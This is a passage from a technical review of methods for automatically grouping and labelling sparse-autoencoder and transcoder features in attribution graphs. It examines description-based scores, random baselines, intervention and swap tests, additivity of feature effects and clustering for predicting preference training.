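Feature detection is partly circular because a language model writes the group's description from descriptions of its members, and the judge then has to match the group's description with one of those members. Suppose a group contains one feature for Texas, one for tennis and one for tax forms. Its description would probably mention all three, so the judge could recognise the tennis feature even though the group has no theme. This is probably why random groups score 22.1%, rather than the 10% expected from guessing.

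The circularity also favours the automatic groups. GPT-5 mini sorted the features by their descriptions, and feature detection measures how well the descriptions within a group match. People had other evidence, including the connections in the graph. A person might put the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan group because it plays the same role as the others on that prompt, which would lower the group's score. The advantage disappears in text detection, which relies more directly on what activates the features.

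Another problem is that the wrong answers all come from ungrouped features, so the judge never has to tell a "Texas" feature from one in a neighbouring "Dallas" or "Oklahoma" group. The boundaries between neighbouring groups are the most likely to be wrong. The automatic method would not have lost points for merging a city with its state, as happened in Arora and colleagues' "Dallas Texas" cluster.

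A single group of everything relevant to the prompt could score very well. Its description might be "Texas, Dallas, capitals and cities", and every wrong answer would come from a feature that the pipeline judged irrelevant. The results fit this concern. Skipping the clean-up phase gave about 11 groups per graph and a feature detection score of 92.3%. With the clean-up, there were about eight groups and the score was slightly higher, at 93.4%. Average group size grew from four features in the smallest run to 26 in the largest, and the score did not fall.

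Grouping more of the relevant features may make the test easier. People grouped about 34 features per graph, out of typically more than 500. Some of the features they left out probably concerned the same things as their groups, so a wrong answer for a "Texas" group could be another Texas feature. When the pipeline sorts a whole graph, it should place most such features in groups, leaving wrong answers that are less similar to the group. This would explain why feature detection stayed between 80% and 84% for runs on up to 200 features, then rose to 93.4% for whole graphs.

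The judge reads a newly written description of the group, not the name that a person or the pipeline gave it on the finished diagram. A group named "Texas" could contain only features for Texas sports and still score well with the description "Texas sports teams". Both tests measure coherence, with some tolerance for mixed groups, but neither checks whether a group's name matches what it contains.

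The tests would be much harder if researchers took the wrong answers from the most similar neighbouring group and dropped the group description. The judge would then see texts for four members of "Texas" and one member of "Oklahoma" and have to find the odd one out, as in Paulo and Belrose's test for single features.

### State capitals and arithmetic

Patel and colleagues also tested the pipeline on a task with a known intermediate step. They wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and looked for a group named after the state or country. The pipeline found one in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the pipeline had failed to group, and in the last it contained none. They also intervened on these groups to test their effect on the answer.

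This is a better test of usefulness than the detection scores, because the expected group does not depend on the pipeline's own output. But a group counts as a success if it has the right name, whatever else it contains. The instructions also seem to have been written with similar prompts in mind. They recommend "say California" over "say a place", suggest keeping neighbouring states, and list "containment verb" among the grammatical groups to dissolve. The 97% therefore shows how well the pipeline can do on a familiar kind of problem.

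With the same instructions, the pipeline grouped a much smaller share of neurons than of transcoder features. On the capitals prompts, it grouped 22% of the neurons and 60% of the features. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons do not represent a clean concept. However, their neuron graphs had about 148 nodes, compared with 45 in the feature graphs, so they probably included more neurons of little importance. The pipeline grouped a similar number of each per graph, 32 neurons and 27 features.

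Arithmetic shows how high scores can accompany a useless explanation. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along two paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model sort the 1,885 resulting group names:

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
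| Tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step of the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

On 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The feature detection score is higher than that of the human-made groups on the 15 reference graphs. The researchers conclude that the tests measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

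The failure probably starts with the descriptions. A feature for sums near 92 and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 may both look like "digits in a numeric context" in ordinary text. If they get the same description, sorting cannot separate them. The judge then scores the group as coherent because the descriptions omit what distinguishes its members.

The groups can still be useful for finding things to investigate. The researchers annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and read the ten it selected. Two were worth presenting. In one, the model completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The graph contained groups about rivers, although the prompt did not mention water. These groups may reflect planning for the river's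 name. Mistakes in group borders matter less in a scan like this than in a finished explanation, because the scan only needs to produce some good leads.

### Comparing human and model descriptions

Researchers can also keep a group fixed and test who describes it better. Arora and colleagues gave an expert and a language model the same information about each of eight groups of neurons that people had made for the Dallas prompt. Both then described what activates each group (its inputs) and which next tokens it promotes or suppresses (its outputs).

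A second language model then used the description to predict the group's attribution profile. For inputs, it predicted a number for each token in the prompts. For outputs, it predicted how the group would change the score of each likely next token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers:

| Group | Inputs, model | Inputs, human | Outputs, model | Outputs, human |
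|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Average of all eight groups | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The model's descriptions were about as good as the expert's for inputs and clearly better for outputs. However, the comparison favoured the model in two ways. The judge was also a language model, and might make better use of descriptions written in a model's style. The researchers also chose the best of 20 descriptions from the model using the same score they reported.

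Choosing the best of 20 descriptions can raise a model's score substantially. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The model's output descriptions scored 0.164 higher than the expert's, and a standard deviation of about 0.09 would be enough to produce that gap even if the model's typical description were no better than the expert's. Selection clearly mattered for input descriptions, where Arora and colleagues report substantial gains from moving from five samples to 20. The method is still reasonable in practice, since generating 20 descriptions takes little compute, but the result doesn't show that models are better than an expert at interpreting these groups.

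A good score also tells us little about the group's members, because the judge predicts their average profile. Suppose a group has three neurons, and the prompt's important tokens are "capital", "state" and "Dallas":

| | "capital" | "state" | "Dallas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Prediction from "responds to Dallas" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

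The correlation between the last two rows is exactly 1, although only one of the three neurons responds to "Dallas". Researchers would have to score the description against each neuron separately to detect that the other two don't respond.

### Scores for untrained models

If a test measures whether features reflect what a model has learned, features from a model that has learned nothing should fail it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models. They trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of the same models with random weights. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE and to score the descriptions by fuzzing.

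The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the judge ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In the largest model, the ROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in smaller models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

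As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so the vectors for two occurrences of "Texas" were unrelated. Scores for that version were close to chance, which shows that the test did not simply give everything a high score.

The control suggests why the random models did so well. In an untrained model, each token still has its own fixed vector, and the random layers transform it in a fairly consistent way. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that reflects the word "Texas" in the text, even though the model has done almost nothing with it. The description "the word Texas" would then predict the feature's activity very well.

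Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two cases. For each feature, let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t, among its strongest examples. The entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature active only on "Texas" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one divided equally among four words has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not increase in the same way. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is good, because the control's features also had high entropy.

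The researchers conclude only that high average scores are insufficient evidence that SAEs capture what trained models learn, not that SAEs fail to do so. Other interpretability researchers seem to have accepted the results as valid but attributed them partly to the particular description pipeline, according to a comment summarising replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* A harder test might separate trained and random models better.

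### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random instead. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
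- The frozen encoder keeps the random input weights, so training can change only the threshold at which each feature becomes active and the direction it adds.

The soft-frozen dictionaries were trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. For the description test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each dictionary, then judged 50 activating texts and 50 random ones per feature. The soft-frozen dictionaries scored about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

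The baseline is less random than it sounds. Training can move a soft-frozen direction from its starting direction r to as far as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any unit vector at right angles to r. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every concept's direction is nearly at right angles to r, so training can give the feature a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept's direction. By comparison, the "short" feature that carried first-letter information had a cosine of only 0.12 with the first-letter direction.

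Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given concept, but a feature can respond to a concept without aligning with it that closely. In both decoder baselines, training can also still adjust the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. The description test measures only when features are active.

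The frozen encoder is therefore the hardest baseline to beat in this test, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Its features are still computed from a trained model's activity, so some random directions should pick up things the model has learned. The result suggests that training the encoder improves how well descriptions fit, but it also confirms that a feature can have a plausible description without that training.

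Other tests give the baselines more support. In sparse probing, researchers use labelled texts to find the feature that best detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, then measure its accuracy. On layer 12 of Gemma, a fully trained dictionary scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.66. Tightening the cosine limit from 0.8 to 0.95 left training much less freedom but lowered the score only to 0.64.

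These close scores could also mean that the tests are too noisy to distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests that includes sparse probing, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin recommends against using two of the other tests because they are unreliable, and found the rest noisier and worse at telling dictionaries apart than researchers had assumed. These findings weaken both any claim that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones and the use of those tests to show that trained dictionaries are good.

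### What the baselines mean for groups

When a language model sorts features by their descriptions, it can group them using connections that are absent from the model under study. Tests of single features don't have this problem. For example, an SAE trained on an untrained model might have separate features for the words "Texas", "Houston" and "Austin". The untrained model has no information that these words are related, but GPT-5 mini does, and would probably put the three features in a group called "Texas places". The judge has this information too, so the group could score very well on both feature detection and text detection even though the connection came from GPT-5 mini.

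Patel and colleagues' random groups cannot rule this out, because all the features in them come from a trained model and trained transcoders. The control shows that the sorting follows meaning, but not that the model under study uses the same relations. The capitals prompts provide some evidence that it does, because their features came from graphs of what influenced the answer.

Sparse probing gives a little direct evidence about sets of features. Korznikov and colleagues repeated it with the five best features for each concept instead of one. On Gemma's layer 12, one type of fully trained dictionary scored 0.85 and its best frozen version scored 0.80. Across six comparisons, the trained dictionaries scored 3% to 8% higher. The researchers treat these small gaps as evidence against the idea that SAEs learn meaningful features collectively when they fail to do so individually.

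But in five of the six comparisons, the gap was wider with five features than with one, which could mean that trained features combine somewhat better. The test also uses labelled examples to select five features that predict the concept. The features in a supernode are not guaranteed to predict its concept, so these scores indicate what a well-chosen set can do, not how good a typical named group is.

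Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, which supply the features in most attribution graphs, and they warn that the gaps may differ in size for transcoders. The most informative control would be to train transcoders with a frozen encoder on Gemma-2-2B, build graphs for the same 15 prompts and run the automatic grouping on them. If those groups also scored around 80% on text detection, the current scores would be very weak evidence about the model. A much lower score would show that the test depends on something the original transcoders learned.

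## Interventions on whole groups

Tests based on descriptions can show that the features in a group are alike, but not that the model uses them together. To test this, researchers change every feature in the group while the model runs and observe how the output changes. They can set the features to zero (ablation) or multiply their activity (steering). If the model uses the "Texas" group to identify the state in the Dallas prompt, ablating the group should make "Austin" less likely.

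### Matched random controls

If silencing a group of features lowers the probability of the right answer, that alone is weak evidence that the group is coherent, because many disturbances can lower it. Suppose silencing 40 "Texas" features lowers the probability of "Austin" from 80% to 30%. If silencing 40 random features lowers it to 35%, most of the fall comes from the size of the disturbance rather than the features' connection to Texas. If silencing the random features only lowers it to 78%, most of the fall is specific to the "Texas" group.

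The random set should match the group's layers as well as its size, since a change in an early layer passes through more of the model than a change in a late one. Hod and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2021, testing clusters of neurons against random ones.

A matched random control rules out the possibility that any similar set of features would have the same effect, but it doesn't show that every feature in the group contributes. In the invented group of five "Texas" features described earlier, two features caused the whole fall, yet the group would still cause a much larger fall than five random features.

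### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo used matched random controls to test probe prompting, their automatic method for grouping the features in an attribution graph. It works like this:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five probe prompts, which vary the concepts but keep a similar sentence structure.
2. The method measures each feature's activity on every probe and summarises it in an activation signature. This is a short list of numbers, such as how often the feature peaks on the same token and how widely its activity spreads.
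3. Fixed rules use the signature to give each feature one of four roles.
4. Features with the same role and the same name form a group.

The method tries the rules in the order below and stops at the first that fits:

| Role | Main rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one particular word, in at least 80% of the probes | "iPhone" |
| Say | Peaks almost only on function words such as "is" and "the", in layer 7 or later | "Say (Austin)" |
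| Relationship | Activity spreads across much of each probe | "(capital) related" |
| Concept | Most remaining features, which often peak on several related words | "Hopper" |

The method names a "say" feature using the nearest content word within seven tokens. It linked the feature active on "is" to the word "capital" in this way. On the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)".

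A researcher can trace each feature's role back to a rule, which is harder when a language model does the sorting. But people chose the rules, so the four roles may not reflect natural divisions among the features. Birardi and Paulo checked this by clustering the signatures of about 8,000 features. The best number of clusters was 8, 10 or 13, depending on which of three standard criteria they used. When they ran k-means with four clusters, the results agreed moderately with the roles, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

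They describe the roles as a deliberate "coarse-graining" of a finer structure. The exact cut-offs matter little, since moving any of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. Dividing the features into more roles could still be equally justified.

### Swapping other states for Texas

The researchers test these groups with a swap. On a prompt about a city in another state, such as Oakland, they suppress the features for that city, its state and the state's capital. They then amplify features from the Dallas graph and check whether the model answers "Austin".

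The Dallas graph was the only one with published human groups, so Birardi and Paulo kept it as the target and used the other 49 states as starting points. They always took the suppressed features from the automatic groups and varied only the amplified ones:

| Features amplified | States redirected to "Austin" | Average number of features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
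| Human-made groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| 200 most influential features | 1 of 49 | 200 |
| Human-chosen features with shuffled group names | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to favour either method. The difference in the number of features is more informative. If four well-chosen features work nearly as well as 97, many of the 97 may contribute little, so the automatic groups' success does not show that every member belongs.

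According to the paper's appendix, the control that scored zero used the human-chosen features with their group names shuffled, though the main text calls it "random". A swap meant to amplify "Texas" therefore amplified other features from the same graph. This control is harder to beat than a set of unrelated features, and its zero score suggests that the names match the right features.

The comparison with the most influential features is less even. For the named groups, the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital, and counted a success if any worked. They tried each set of influential features only as a whole, though at different strengths.

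In an earlier run, Birardi and Paulo gave the influential features the automatic labels and used the same seven combinations. The sets of 21, 100 and 200 features then succeeded on 63%, 69% and 82% of states, the last matching the automatic groups' 40 of 49. Birardi and Paulo reject that run as a control because the sets borrowed the labels. The run still suggests that separating city, state and capital features, so that a researcher can amplify some and leave out others, matters more to the groups' success than which features they include. Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain the success, since the shuffled groups had the same number of attempts and never succeeded.

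### Swaps on four kinds of question

Birardi and Paulo then ran swaps on four kinds of question: the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book a character appears in, the founder of the company behind a product, and the first name of a painting's artist. Each question involves three concepts, such as the character, the book and the author.

For every swap, the researchers also tried three matched random sets, drawn from outside all the relevant groups. Another control used the most influential features, up to the same total influence as the group. The share of successful swaps was as follows:

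| Questions | Pairs | Named groups, best of all attempts | Named groups, best fixed combination | Named groups, all three concepts | Matched random sets | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 31.5% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 23.5% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

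Intervening on the named groups clearly worked better than both controls for capitals, books and products, but the result for paintings is much weaker. On the 56 pairs of paintings with results for both methods, interventions succeeded 16.1% of the time with the named groups and 7.1% with the most influential features, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

The paper reports a success rate of 4.6% for single random sets on US capitals, but only 0.7% for the best of three sets with extra attempts. This is puzzling, because more attempts should not lower the rate. Both figures are far below 72.8%, so the conclusion holds whichever figure is wrong.

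The controls also show that checking only whether the original answer disappears would be misleading. At the default strength, random sets removed that answer in 74% to 88% of pairs, and in three of the four domains they removed it more often than the named groups did. A researcher who silenced a "Texas" group and saw "Austin" disappear could easily have got the same result with random features. Making a particular new answer appear is much harder, and random sets almost never did it.

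A swap counts as a success if the new answer appears anywhere in the model's continuation. This rule is fairly generous, so some successes are less clear-cut than others. In a swap from Minnesota to Florida that the researchers list as a success, the first token was "Beach", and "Tallahassee" reached a probability of only about 30% three tokens later. The same rule applied to all the methods, so it cannot explain the gap between their results.

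### Choosing the groups and the strength

The 72.8% on US capitals is the share of pairs for which at least one of many attempts worked. The researchers tried all seven combinations at a default strength of 20, which added 20 times each target feature's original contribution. If these failed, they tried other strengths from 0.1 to 20. With state and capital features at the default strength, without further search, the success rate was 43.6%.

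Most of the gain came from choosing the combination. Taking the best of the seven combinations for each pair raised the rate to 69.8%, and searching over strengths added only three percentage points. Amplifying all three concepts was the best option in only 15% of the US pairs.

For books, adding the character's features to those for the book and author cut success from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo explain that the character and city features represent what the model reads, while the other features represent what it should produce. Using three groups at strength 20 may also disturb the model too much, but that would not explain the whole drop. When the researchers tried other strengths with all three concepts, success on books rose only to 15.6%.

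This is good evidence that the groups have different functions. If "character", "book" and "author" were arbitrary subsets of one large group, adding one should not undo the effect of the others. But the evidence does not show which features within each group produce its effect.

Some failures also point to mistakes in the labels. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, another Kansas city, instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" features seem to represent cities in Kansas more than its capital. When the researchers amplified the "company" features for the headset maker Oculus, the model favoured "Rift", the product's name, over the founder's name. These explanations were proposed after the results were known, and each rests on a single example, but they show how an intervention can reveal that a label is too broad or too narrow when a description test would miss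 it.

### Removing clusters on the capitals prompts

Arora and colleagues tested their clusters of neurons by setting one cluster at a time to zero. On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. For 22 of the 25 clusters with reported results, setting the cluster to zero changed that probability by less than three percentage points.

The exceptions mostly fit their labels. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which suggests that the model still tended to name a place but had less information about which state was involved. Removing a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. The same removal on a prompt about California produced "California" at 87.1%, so the cluster seems to have the same function for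 more than one state.

Arora and colleagues had no random control for these tests. The many clusters whose removal had little effect partly serve as one, since they show that removing just any cluster is not enough to produce a large effect. However, they were not matched in size or importance to the clusters that did have large effects.

In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, removing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced "Austin" from almost 100% to 1%. The researchers describe this cluster as a broad one for capitals, so its label is much too narrow.

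On the addition problem 18 + 24, removing or doubling any single cluster left the model's top answer unchanged. Removing a cluster labelled "sums near 42" left the probability of "42" at 93.8%, about the same as after most other removals. The cluster may still have a function, because other clusters may supply the same information when it is missing.

On their 100 prompts about capitals, Patel and colleagues ran a similar check on the groups that GPT-5 mini had named after the state or country. Setting a group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it, including on prompts that the model had originally got wrong. These changes are in the expected directions, but the paper reports no random control for this test. Attribution graphs keep the features that most influence the output, so many sets of features from the same graph might produce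 similar changes. Comparing each group with other features of similar influence would show whether the effects are specific to the named groups.

### Labels and effects on harmful medical advice

Arora and colleagues also applied their method to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. They sorted the neurons into 20 clusters using more than 150 variants of the prompt. On the original prompt, they removed or doubled each cluster, sampled 50 answers, and used another language model to grade them. Without any intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

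| Cluster label | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled | Correlation with harmful answers across the variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% | −0.70 |
| cautious medication hedging | 54% | 26% | −0.29 |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% | −0.57 |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% | 0.24 |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% | 0.56 |

The "pills safety redirect" cluster behaves as its label suggests. Removing it makes harmful advice much more common, and doubling it makes such advice slightly less common. The "cautious medication hedging" cluster also behaves as its label suggests, though the effect of doubling it is within the margin of error.

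Other labels would lead someone trying to make the model safer to choose the wrong intervention. Removing the group labeled "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, although the label suggests that the model would become less careful. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 56%, rather than lowering it as the label suggests. Doubling the "safety refusal trigger" also made harmful answers more common.

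One possible reason is that the method traces only the first token of the answer. A cluster might promote a cautious opening word but have a different effect on the advice that follows. The clusters may also mix neurons with different functions, or removing them may disturb something unrelated to safety.

Doubling a cluster raised the share of harmful answers for 17 of the 20 clusters, regardless of label, and the median share was 42%. Disturbing the model in almost any way may therefore make harmful answers to this prompt more likely. If so, the right comparison for a doubled cluster is closer to 42% than to 28%, and the 38% for "unsafe pill advice framing" is no sign that the cluster promotes unsafe advice. Doubling random sets of neurons as a control would test this.

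The most extreme results are too large for this explanation. Removing the "pills safety redirect" cluster gave 88%, compared with a median of 35% for all removals. Doubling another cluster, which responds to a single word in the prompt, gave 90%. But removing "pills safety redirect" also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so even this effect was not limited to safety.

### Whether members' effects add up

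To find out what each member contributes, a researcher could change the members one at a time and add up the effects, but this works only if the effects are independent. Suppose a group has two features, A and B, and a researcher measures the probability of "Austin" with every combination:

| Features left active | Effects that add up | Either feature is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 80% |
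| A only | 60% | 80% |
| B only | 50% | 80% |
| Neither | 30% | 30% |

In the middle column, silencing B causes a 20-point drop, silencing A causes a 30-point drop, and silencing both causes a 50-point drop. In the right-hand column, silencing both still causes a 50-point drop, but silencing either feature alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far real features depart from simple addition. For a set S of features left active, let g(S) be the model's response, such as its preference for one answer over another. They fit an additive model,

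g(S) ≈ c + Σᵢ∈S θᵢ

where c is a constant and θᵢ is the effect of feature i. They then compute the share of the variation in g that the best additive model fails to explain:

SAR₁ = (variance of the errors) / (variance of g)

SAR₁ is 0 for the middle column above. For the right-hand column, the best additive model predicts 92.5%, 67.5%, 67.5% and 42.5%. Each prediction is off by 12.5 points, so SAR₁ = 156.25 / 468.75 = 1/3.

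For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features in one layer and removed different subsets of them. They measured the response to 384 subsets, using 256 to fit an additive model, which sums a separate effect for each feature, and 128 to test it. Across three language models and six tasks, the additive model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured responses. Adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.996.

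They also compared the features with random mixtures of the same 16 contributions, a control similar to a matched random set. The mixtures were chosen so that their total stayed the same. The SAE features combined more simply than the mixtures in all 18 pairings of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model left 2.2% of the variation unexplained for the SAE features and 12.0% for the mixtures. This suggests that training finds units whose effects are unusually easy to combine.

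Steering was much less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B and measured how 1,024 combinations of them affected the model's answers to 1,400 exam questions. An additive model of these effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the real results. Including terms for pairs of features reduced the unexplained variation to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.78.

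The swap tests also amplify many features at once, so they may resemble steering more than removal. In one of Birardi and Paulo's tests on products, amplifying all 67 Facebook features redirected the model to Mark Zuckerberg, but amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential never did. The features therefore seem to work together, but the test used only strengths of 20 and above. Some other swaps failed at 20 and succeeded at lower strengths, so a smaller set of Facebook features might also have worked at a lower strength.

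Ma and colleagues studied the most active features at one token and in one layer, not named groups. A supernode can span many layers, so silencing an early member may also change later ones. In all three language models, Ma and colleagues' additive model fitted factual recall less well than it fitted simple copying, and the Dallas prompt is a factual question. Researchers would have to test subsets of a real supernode to know whether its members' effects are additive.

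### Predicting effects from activity

Grouping methods based on co-activation assume that features active in the same places are likely to do related things. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this assumption can fail. Suppose two features are always active together at the same strength, but only one affects the answer. Both are equally correlated with the answer, so researchers have to intervene on the features to find out which one matters, however much ordinary text they collect.

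Researchers can use the model's gradient to estimate the effect of an intervention without running it. The estimated effect on the output F is Δ·∇F, where Δ is the change the intervention makes to the activation vector and ∇F gives the rate at which F changes with each entry of that vector. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with a prediction from a linear probe, which fits a straight line relating the feature's activity to the output across prompts.

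Researchers removed single features from four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Among removals that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for any feature active only earlier in the prompt. The comparison therefore puts the probe at a disadvantage, but the problem is common, since many features on the Dallas prompt are active on "Dallas" and not on the last word.

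Guo and colleagues used gradients to select up to ten features for each task. For every combination of model and task, removing these sets changed the output on new prompts more than removing sets chosen by correlation. A group chosen only by activity may therefore include features that contribute little to the answer, although a larger effect doesn't make a set coherent.

This gives some support to Arora and colleagues' decision to cluster neurons by gradient-based profiles. But gradients are accurate only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues added a feature's direction at its maximum observed strength, the gradient almost always predicted the direction of the effect correctly. At five times that strength, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Some of the swaps above used strengths of 20.

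### Interventions that change which features are active

Another complication is that an intervention can change the set of active features that the group came from. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in TopK SAEs, which score every feature, keep the k highest-scoring ones and set the rest to zero.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring features, k is 2, and three features score 5.0 for Texas law, 3.0 for Austin and 2.9 for Texas music. The SAE keeps Texas law and Austin. If silencing a feature in the previous layer lowers Austin's score to 2.8, Texas music takes its place. Austin's activity drops from 3.0 to 0, and Texas music's rises from 0 to 2.9 although its score hasn't changed. An attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it would predict only that Austin falls to 2.8.

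In five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, silencing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the change in activity by one measure. Reducing a feature's activity by a tenth changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases.

Li proposes a "margin graph", which predicts the new score of every feature and then selects the top k again. In the main test, this cut the typical error in predicted feature activity from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. A researcher who silences a "Texas" group found on the original prompt may therefore activate other Texas features that were missing from the original graph because they were just below the cutoff.

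These substitutions, in which some features switch on and others switch off, may reflect the SAE more than the language model. Li's estimates of changes in the model's output on subject-verb agreement were less accurate with the margin graph's predictions than with the ordinary graph's. The features that switched on or off implied a bigger change than occurred in the model. The effect also depends on how an SAE selects its features. In a pair of SAEs that kept every feature with a positive score, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

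## Predicting what training will change

If a group of features tracks something a model can learn, the group's activity on the training data should indicate how training will change the model. Researchers can predict the change before training and check it afterwards. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla et al., June 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with 814 clusters of features and about 260,000 training examples.

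### Preference data

Chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers, and then preference training, in which they learn from comparisons between a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Ai2 (2026), a research institute that builds open language models, explains that hundreds of thousands of these comparisons together signal which behaviours the model should strengthen or suppress. They can also teach behaviours nobody intended. For example, if chosen answers tend to contain more emojis, the model may learn to use emojis even if they weren't the reason for the choice.

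The Goodfire team used Dolci, Ai2's public preference dataset, and a common training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each example, DPO minimises

−log σ(βM), where M = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model currently gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave to that answer before preference training. β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. M rises as the model shifts towards the chosen answer, so training increases M.

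The researchers predict what the model will learn by comparing the features active in chosen answers with those active in rejected ones. They first group the features into clusters, because feature splitting often makes single features too narrow for this comparison.

### From co-activation to 814 clusters

The team trained a dictionary of about 65,000 features on Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning. They then recorded whether each feature was active in each sample of text, ignoring how strongly. For every pair of features g and h, they computed the mutual information

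MI(g, h) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of a and b, which are each 1 for "active" and 0 for "inactive", and p is the share of samples with that pattern. Frequent features can share more information simply because there is more uncertainty about them, so the researchers divided by the features' entropies:

NMI(g, h) = MI(g, h) / √(H(g)H(h))

This normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 for unrelated features and 1 if each feature completely determines the other. In the earlier example, feature A is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, feature B in 80, and both in 60. Their mutual information is 0.167 bits and their entropies are 0.469 and 0.402 bits, so their NMI is 0.167/0.434 ≈ 0.38.

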